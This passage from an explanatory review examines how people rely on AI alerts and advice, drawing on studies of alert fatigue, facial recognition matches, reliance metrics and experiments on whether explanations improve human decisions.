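If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the required ratio is 1 when half of the images contain a target and 99 when one in a hundred does. A searcher who demands more evidence as targets become rarer is therefore following the rule. She makes a mistake if a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb in a suitcase, and she gives the rarity of bombs more weight than the harm of missing one.

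The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. Slowing people down didn't help, and neither did having them search in pairs. Only one change helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also led them to raise more false alarms. The researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and gave feedback on accuracy only during those bursts.

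People in these experiments looked for objects in pictures, and in most of them 2% to 5% of the pictures contained a target. The courier analyst reads files, but if the effect carries over, she will gradually require stronger evidence before taking any alert seriously. That would be easy to mistake for distrust of the system, although it could happen with alerts from any source.

### Alert fatigue in security centres

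Computer security analysts do this work every day. In a security operations centre, they watch alerts about an organisation's network and decide which ones to investigate. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in their attention and judgement when too many alerts reveal no real threat. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 publications, cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to real attacks. That is a far lower share than in the courier example.

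According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts under this pressure write rules that suppress whole categories of alert, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. A skilled attacker can hide in the categories that nobody reads. These habits also combine two kinds of failure, trusting the system too little and trusting it too much. An analyst who reads only the alerts marked "critical" ignores most of the system's alerts, but she trusts its ranking when deciding which ones to skip.

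Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who work in these centres for *99% False Positives* (2022). Many of the alarms analysts complained about were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour is legitimate. For example, a system administrator who scans the network for weak points does much the same thing as an intruder. As with the suspected courier's call to a garage, the analyst has to look outside the system's data to learn that the alert is false.

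This evidence comes mostly from analysts' descriptions of their own work. It shows convincingly that they find the volume of alerts exhausting and take shortcuts, but it doesn't show how many real attacks they miss as a result.

### When reviewers accept a false match

The best-known observations of people accepting false alerts come from London, where Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition. In an independent report published in 2019, they analysed 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and judged the other 26 credible enough to stop the person, but four of those people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified 8.

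The officers rejected 16 matches, but almost two-thirds of the people they stopped were not the people on the watchlist. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening. Nobody checked who the people in the rejected matches were, so we don't know whether the officers also let a wanted person go. The software has improved greatly since then, but comparing a stranger with a photograph is still difficult.

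Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, note that the average person is right only 70% to 80% of the time when judging whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar face. Training on the job may not help much. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. An algorithm that searches a large database returns the people who look most like the person in the photograph, so the false candidates are the ones a reviewer is most likely to mistake for that person.

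Reviewers who are unsure of their own judgment may adopt the machine's. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which pairs of faces came with labels from an invented algorithm. The labels were right on 60% of the pairs, wrong on 20% and undecided on the rest. People did better on pairs with a correct label and worse on pairs with a wrong one, even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

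Hua and colleagues then measured how people change their minds. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, still well below the system's own. They switched to the system's answer on about 16% of the trials where it was right and 18% of those where it was wrong. These shares include trials where the person already agreed with the system, so they don't directly measure how readily people gave way. But people showed little sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. Their own confidence mattered more. When the system was wrong, they adopted its answer on 33% of the trials where they had been guessing and 7% of those where they had felt certain.

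Mueller and colleagues gave participants the real output of a face recognition system that judged all 160 pairs correctly, and told them that it had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. No participant matched the system's score, because people kept overruling it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people in five earlier experiments also overturned correct verdicts, and that they failed to correct wrong ones.

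Impostors are rare in passport checks, and in Mueller's experiments only 10% of the pairs showed two different people. Participants who saw only a verdict of "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to say "match". This shift appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected the answers they gave before seeing each verdict. Participants who saw a similarity score instead shifted less. In earlier work by Papesh and Goldinger, which Mueller and colleagues summarise, people without a computer's help missed about half of the mismatches when these were rare, compared with a quarter when they made up half of the pairs.

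People tend to miss whichever answer is rare, which suggests that a more accurate system can push reviewers from one mistake towards the other. Almost every alert in the courier queue is false, so the analyst gets used to dismissing alerts and may dismiss a real courier. In the Met's recent deployments, only about one alert in 200 was false, so an officer there could get used to accepting alerts and miss a false one.

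### Angela Lipps and Taki Allen

Two American cases from 2025 are often cited as examples of police trusting a machine too much. Maria Lungu and Steven L. Johnson of the University of Virginia describe both in a Salon commentary. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly connected her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. In Baltimore, an AI camera system mistook a bag of Doritos in the pocket of Taki Allen, a 17-year-old student, for a gun. Police drew their weapons and handcuffed him before searching him and finding the crisps.

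In the Lipps case, *The Forum*, a newspaper in Fargo, North Dakota, reported that a detective had compared images of the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs. The detective was therefore reviewing the match mostly by looking for the same resemblance that had produced it. Her bank records, which placed her in Tennessee, were independent evidence and helped to clear her. An investigator could have asked for them before the arrest.

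The Allen case is not a clear example of blind trust. In a letter to families quoted by news outlets, the school's principal wrote that the district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming there was no weapon. The principal still reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The reviewers had judged the alert correctly, but their decision didn't stop the response that the alert had already started.

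### Why reviewers lean one way or the other

Under heavy workload, people seem to favour whichever answer is quicker to give. In a security centre, an analyst can close an alert in seconds but may need hours to investigate it, so pressure leads to dismissals. In a face-matching task, the system has already supplied an answer, so agreeing with it takes the least effort. Hua's participants changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after seeing the faces for two seconds, and on 14.8% after seeing them for ten. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of wrong verdicts they accepted, but the system made only two errors in each condition, too few for a firm conclusion.

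How easily people can check an alert matters at least as much. Air traffic controllers can look at the radar. Dixon's students had to do arithmetic, and Hua's participants could not look at the faces again after the verdict appeared, so those who doubted themselves had nothing else to consult. The courier analyst needs three days for each file, so she can open only about 80 a year and has to dismiss almost every alert, however well she judges the system. If she picked those 80 at random, they would contain fewer than one courier on average.

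Feedback also changes how reviewers respond. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who were told after every trial whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report a rare target, because they learned how rare targets were. Without feedback, as in the mine-detection task, people may never find out that a system raises too many false alarms.

Most real reviewers are somewhere in between, because they learn only about the alerts they pursue. A police officer who stops the wrong person usually finds out within minutes, and the courier analyst finds out after three days that a file was a waste of time. But if she dismisses an alert about a real courier, she will probably never know. She will see dozens of false alarms and no wrongly dismissed couriers, so she will keep learning to dismiss more alerts, even if she already dismisses too many.

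## How is the effect of an explanation measured?

When an analyst dismisses an alert after reading the reasons for it, the reasons may have shown her that the case was weak, or she may have been about to dismiss it anyway. Researchers can't tell which unless they know what she would have decided without reading them.

### Answer, advice, answer again

In the standard experiment, a participant judges a case, sees the AI's answer and then judges the case again. One randomly chosen group sees only the AI's answer, and another also sees an explanation. Both groups get the same cases and the same advice, so a difference in how they revise their answers should come from the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this design or a version with more steps.

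In a typical experiment from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people each classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After each first answer, half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. For the other half, LIME also highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict. Participants could then change their answer, and they earned 12 cents for every correct one.

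The first answer matters because people often agree with an AI without relying on it. If a participant thinks a review is fake and the AI's verdict is also "fake", her final answer will match the AI's even if she ignored it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) argues that a single answer given with AI support can't show whether the participant relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

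But asking people for a first answer may change their second. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case may stick to their own answer and give the AI less weight, so the design may understate overreliance. The courier analyst normally has no earlier opinion, because she opens the record in response to the alert. It isn't clear how much the first answer matters. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and showed the AI's prediction either at once or after a first answer. They found no clear difference in accuracy, but Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and questioned how similar the two groups were.

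### What questionnaires, agreement and accuracy miss

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they trust the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers to a trust questionnaire with how often they followed the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether an explanation improved people's decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more trust were more likely to switch to correct advice but also more likely to give in to wrong advice.

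Counting how often people agree with the AI measures behaviour, but it doesn't show whether they agree when the AI is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same rate of agreement can lead to very different accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 8 of 12 yes-or-no cases, and a person follows it in 8. If the 4 answers she overrules are the AI's 4 errors, she gets all 12 right. If she overrules 4 correct answers and follows all 4 errors, she gets only 4 right.

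When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often tends to raise their final accuracy, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the overall gains are not evidence that people got better at recognising bad advice.

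### Two ratios instead of one score

Schemmer and colleagues measure the two kinds of success separately, using only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

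RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right

RSR = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right

Each ratio runs from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgement would score 1 on both.

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 60, only the AI is right in 20, only the person is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. The person would score 70 alone, and the AI would score 80. The table shows what she might do with and without explanations, assuming she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

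| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Holds out when only she is right | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| RAIR | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 88 | 94 |
| Correct final answers | 76 | 78 |

Her accuracy rises by two points while her resistance to the AI's errors halves. Both results also fall short of the 80 she would have scored by accepting every answer without looking at the case. To beat the AI, she has to save more cases by holding out than she loses by refusing good advice:

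RSR × (cases where only she is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

Without explanations, she corrects 4 of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrides 8 of its correct recommendations. With explanations, she corrects 2 mistakes and wrongly overrides 4 correct recommendations. Her score moves closer to the AI's only because she accepts more of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

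The ratios also show whether she can tell good advice from bad. Without explanations, she follows the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. With explanations, both figures are 80%. Whenever RAIR and RSR add up to 1, as they do here, a person follows correct and incorrect advice at the same rate. This was nearly true of Schemmer and colleagues' control group, which saw no explanations and switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time.

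Researchers count overreliance in different ways, so their rates can be hard to compare. Overreliance usually means accepting a wrong recommendation. By that definition, the person in the example over-relies in 16 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, even without explanations, but in 10 of those 16 she had already made the same mistake herself. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the other 6, where the AI's advice led her to abandon a correct answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of their 22 studies used the broader definition and 10 used the two ratios.

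The ratios leave out most of the data. In the hotel experiment, the AI was wrong about 8 of each participant's 16 reviews. Someone whose first answers were right about half the time would have had only about four chances to resist a wrong verdict. Four cases are too few to measure one person reliably, so the ratios are more useful for comparing groups.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

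A person can lose points by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these losses. Their *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They also compare her score with the score an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between her answer and the AI's in each case.

In the 100-case example, the ideal decision-maker would score 90 if the information on the screen were enough to settle every disagreement. She couldn't score more, because in the remaining 10 cases both answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues also calculate what she would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but could choose the best cases for it. The points she loses under this restriction are the *reliance loss*. The gap between her restricted score and the real person's score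 is the *discrimination loss*.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the person follows the AI | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Ideal score | 90 | 90 |
| Ideal score at that reliance level | 88 | 86 |
| Actual score | 76 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 2 | 4 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 8 |

Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. That gap is 10 points here. Dividing by it lets them compare experiments with different scoring.

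Discrimination loss can fall even when a person gets no better at telling good advice from bad, as in the example, where it drops from 12 to 8. Someone who follows the AI more often has fewer choices left to get wrong, and someone who always follows it has no discrimination loss.

The method can still change how researchers interpret an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would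 have gained little by considering their answers as well as the AI's. This made the experiment a poor test of complementary performance.

The ideal score is hard to estimate because it depends on how much the available information reveals. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the ideal decision-maker as if she had learned from the same outcomes she was predicting, which overstates what anyone could achieve. They report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. The overstatement could be large for the courier analyst if calls to the armed group and calls to a garage look identical on her screen, because even an ideal decision-maker couldn't tell them apart.

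Guo and colleagues also point out that an explanation would not help an ideal decision-maker, who could work out everything in it from the case and the AI's answer. It can help real people only because they overlook or misread some of that information.

### Preferences and easier tasks

Testing real decisions is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a *proxy task*, a simpler task whose results they hope will also apply to real decisions. A common proxy task is predicting the AI's output, which was also one of the measures planned for DARPA's programme. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks do apply to real decisions.

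One study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It supported its answer with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In a separate experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and the explanations.

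| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when they had to make the decision themselves. They liked and trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. A designer who relied on the preferences of the real system's users would therefore have chosen the version that led to more missed errors. The proxy task would not have shown this difference either, because people correctly predicted the AI's decisions 64% of the time with either explanation.

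Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. They did not measure attention directly, so this remains a conjecture. It is consistent with a small follow-up in which 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them look more closely. The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results, but they always used the same kind of task and an invented AI.

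### Common targets and fairly accurate AI

Even an experiment with real decisions may use a mix of cases very unlike that in surveillance. Schemmer and colleagues' model for detecting fake reviews was 86% accurate, but they showed participants equal numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. Half of the reviews were therefore fake, and half of the model's verdicts were wrong. Jakubik and colleagues asked people to approve or reject loans with advice from a model that was 85% accurate, but on the 12 applications they selected, it was right 8 times, wrongly recommended approval twice and wrongly recommended rejection twice.

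| Setting | Share of AI outputs that were right |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 50% |
| Loan applications (Jakubik and colleagues) | 67% |
| Fat content of meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 75% |
| London facial recognition alerts, year to September 2025 | 99.5% |
| Alerts in the invented courier search | 0.9% |

The last two rows count only alerts, while the laboratory figures cover every answer the AI gave.

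Researchers balance their cases because they can't measure how well people resist the AI's errors if it hardly makes any, or how well people recognise true alerts if hardly any alerts are true. If each participant reviewed 16 randomly chosen alerts from the courier queue, about 87% of participants would never see a real courier.

But the balance of cases can decide whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose the analyst would dismiss all 10,090 courier alerts if she judged the records alone, and suppose the ratios from the 100-case example applied to her. Without explanations, she would accept 54 of the 90 true alerts and about 6,000 of the 10,000 false ones. With explanations, she would accept 72 true alerts and about 8,000 false ones. Her accuracy would fall from about 40% to 21%, although the same change in behaviour raised it from 76% to 78% in the example. She would find 18 more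 couriers but accept about 2,000 more false alarms, which would add about 6,000 working days at three days a file. The explanations could still be worthwhile if missing a courier is bad enough.

The ratios would probably change too, since people adjust to the advice they get. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two versions of an AI, one trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. Participants were worse at judging when to follow the unbalanced version, whereas using the balanced version could improve their judgement over time. The researchers had predicted that people would find it harder to judge advice that kept pointing to the same disease.

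Every item in the courier queue likewise flags a person as a possible courier. The comparison is loose because the study skewed the AI's training data and did not make the targets themselves rare. Its participants were also members of the public, as in most of this research. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices rather than people who do such work for a living, and that 7 used a simulated AI.

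## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

People who get an AI recommendation with an explanation usually make better decisions than people without AI. But when everyone gets the recommendation and only some people also get an explanation, most experiments find little or no difference in accuracy. Much of the apparent disagreement about explanations comes from mixing up these two comparisons.

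### Explained advice, bare advice and no advice

An agency deciding whether to buy the invented courier system needs the *no-AI comparison*, which shows what the alerts and their explanations achieve together. If it already has the alerts and is considering adding explanations, it needs the *advice-only comparison*, in which all analysts see the same alerts but only some see the explanations. A vendor could truthfully quote a large gain from the no-AI comparison even if the explanations had contributed nothing.

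Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, made both comparisons. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks, to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Some participants saw only its verdict, while others also saw a heatmap that coloured the ten words with the most weight in the model.

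People without any help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model's verdict raised their accuracy to 61.9%, and the verdict with a heatmap raised it to 72.5%. The heatmap itself therefore added 10.6 of the 21.4 points gained over working without AI, which is a large effect by the standards of this research.

Most of it seems to have come from people agreeing with the model more often. Participants with the heatmap accepted 78.7% of its verdicts. If they had picked those verdicts at random, they would still have scored about 71%:

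0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.712

The first product is the share of reviews where participants would have followed a correct verdict, and the second is the share where they would have overruled a wrong one. Their actual score was only about one point higher. Together, the two figures imply participants accepted roughly 79% of the correct verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones.

Lai and Tan also coloured words at random for one group. This random heatmap still made people accept more verdicts than no heatmap did, although the real one had a larger effect. People who were told that the model was about 87% accurate, but were given no explanation, were right 74.6% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw the heatmap. No group came close to the 87% it could have reached by accepting every verdict.

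### When people are about as accurate as the AI

The hotel-review model was so much better than the participants that almost anything that made them follow it would have raised their scores. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) pointed this out in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* and tried to narrow the gap between participants and model. Their participants saw eight facts about a person from 1994 US census data, such as age, occupation and years of education, and said whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. After practising on 20 cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's.

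Zhang and colleagues compared nine people who saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's answer with nine who saw the answer alone. The participants were right about 63% to 65% of the time by themselves, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer or in their final accuracy, which was slightly lower with the bar chart. But with nine people per group, the experiment could probably have detected only a very large effect.

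Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also used income data, along with predictions of whether offenders would be re-arrested. The AI's prediction generally made people more accurate, but the evidence that an explanation added anything was inconclusive. The researchers noted that without a group that saw the prediction without an explanation, they might have concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that explainable AI improves decisions.

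Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, published at a conference in 2021. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was even more accurate. For example, in a follow-up study on fake hotel reviews, people scored 54.6% alone and 74.0% with help, while the model alone scored 86.3%. Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a real chance of correcting the other.

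They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 completing each condition. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Its explanations for the reviews highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, the explanations were short arguments that a researcher had adapted from a test-preparation book or written in the same style.

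The comparison group in this experiment saw the AI's confidence score as well as its answer. The explanations were therefore tested against more informative advice than in Lai and Tan's experiment, where the comparison was with the AI's answer alone.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when the highlighted words were added. People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone, which is complementary performance, even without explanations. The other two tasks gave similar results. This null result is much more informative than the one from Zhang and colleagues. With 100 people per group and fairly uniform scores, the beer results are hard to reconcile with explanations raising accuracy by more than about one percentage point.

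Average accuracy was stable, but on the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. When the AI was wrong about book reviews, however, people did about 5% better with explanations than with confidence scores alone, possibly because most of the AI's mistakes were obvious and participants learned to be wary of it.

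The finding that explanations bring no overall gain has stronger support from later work than the finding that they increase overreliance. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, overreliance accounted for only a small part of the losses on the law school questions, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found no clear increase in overreliance.

### When the AI's mistakes should be easy to see

The case for explanations depends heavily on people noticing when a model's output is based on a bad reason. Participants in two sets of experiments had a good opportunity to notice this.

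In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, published in final form in 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in one New York City neighbourhood after getting predictions from a simple model that added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used either two facts about the flat or eight. Some participants saw the whole formula and others saw only the predicted price. The explanation was certain to be faithful because the formula was the model itself.

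The first experiment also included a group with no model, so it allowed both comparisons. On ordinary flats, people with a model made smaller errors than people without one. Showing them the formula did not reduce the errors further. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact version. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because on average its errors were smaller than theirs. People who saw the eight-fact formula did slightly worse than the other groups with a model.

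The researchers then showed everyone two unusual flats for which the model's predictions were far too high. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula showed that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, yet people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The other was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors on it than people who saw only the prediction, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

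A second experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth gave nearly the same results. Later experiments suggest that the formula did harm by taking up so much attention that people overlooked the flats' strange layout. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note saying that the flats were unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. When people priced every flat before they saw the model, those with the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. The harm is well established for this task, but the evidence comes from only two flats, and the model was wrong about both for the same reason.

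*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether professionals would do better at spotting a bad reason. In the experiment, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and the clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

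The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the AI model. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who looked at the highlighted area had the information they needed to distrust the model.

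Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, and biased advice with explanations lowered it by 9.1. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the difference at 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from slight harm to preventing more than half of the loss in accuracy. Each clinician also saw only three cases with biased advice, which left little time to learn that something was wrong with it.

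In the results for the unbiased model, it is easy to credit the explanation with the effect of the advice. The journal's summary reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points, compared with no AI, when they saw the model's predictions with explanations. Predictions without explanations raised it by 2.9 points. The difference between the two gains is 1.5 points, and their confidence intervals overlap so much that it could easily be chance.

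| Experiment | No AI | Advice only | Advice and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51.1% | 61.9% | 72.5% | 87% |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 89% (with confidence score) | 88% | 84% |
| Diagnosis, unbiased model (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% | – |
| Diagnosis, biased model (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% | – |

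The diagnosis figures are the 73.0% baseline plus the reported changes. In every row except the last, people who got AI advice with explanations did better than people with no AI, but only the hotel reviews show a clear gain over advice alone. The flat-price experiments, which measured errors in dollars, found no such gain on ordinary flats.

### Recent trials

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results from a small trial. Each of the 30 participants diagnosed anomalies with advice from an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, in one session with explanations and one with advice alone. Participants performed better with explanations, and also reported more trust in the agent and more confidence in their own answers.

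Like the courier analyst's work, the task involves finding out what lies behind a suspicious signal. But the study split 30 people between three levels of agent accuracy, so the result needs repeating before it can count for much against the larger experiments. It is also worrying that explanations raised trust while the agent's actual accuracy had no significant effect on it. If trust had been calibrated, it would have been higher in the group with the most accurate agent, though the groups may have been too small to show a difference.

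Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of six additional aids, including text and visual explanations. The AI was right about 78% of the time. When it was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right.

The experiment is less helpful on explanations because its published account is inconsistent. According to the summary, text explanations significantly improved accuracy. In the results section, one passage attributes a significant improvement to visual explanations, but the next reports no significant improvement from them. Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret because no group answered a third time without a new aid. Some people might have corrected their answers simply because they had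 another chance to think.

### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. The most relevant one is from 2022, by Schemmer and colleagues, who later ran the hotel-review experiment with the two reliance ratios. It found that people performed better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but it detected no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions.

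According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in decision-making, this meta-analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers. Studies in the same paper often share a task, an AI and a way of recruiting people, so these 44 provide less independent evidence than 44 studies from separate papers would. The meta-analysis also found that explainable AI was more effective with text than with tables of data. This could be due to text itself or just to the particular text tasks researchers chose.

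Two larger meta-analyses are often cited in the same debate but address a different question. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They compared people working with an AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, though it did better than people alone. It tended to do worse than the better of the two when that was the AI, and to do better when it was the people.

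That headline figure gives neither the no-AI comparison nor the advice-only comparison. An explanation could make advice much more useful and still leave people scoring below the AI alone, as the heatmap did with hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in how combinations performed between experiments with and without explanations. But these experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the result is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to see an explanation or not.

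An update from October 2026 also found a deficit. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and recalculate the average with very little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with an AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval includes Vaccaro and colleagues' estimate, so the deficit appears to have persisted and may have grown. The average covers human-AI combinations in general, so it does not isolate the effect of explanations either. It also depends on how accurately the agents read the papers.

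The claim that explanations add nothing on average rests mainly on Schemmer and colleagues' small 2022 meta-analysis and on individual experiments such as Bansal's. The larger pooled studies show that a person working with an AI is often less accurate than the AI alone. They provide much less evidence on whether an explanation improves or worsens the person's decisions.

### Are poor explanations and easy tasks to blame?

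Defenders of explainable AI reply that these averages include many poor explanations and artificial tasks, so an average near zero is no reason to give up on a good explanation in a real job. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) similarly argues that research on AI advice in general may not predict what happens in practice when it relies on proxy tasks and small, easily understood datasets.

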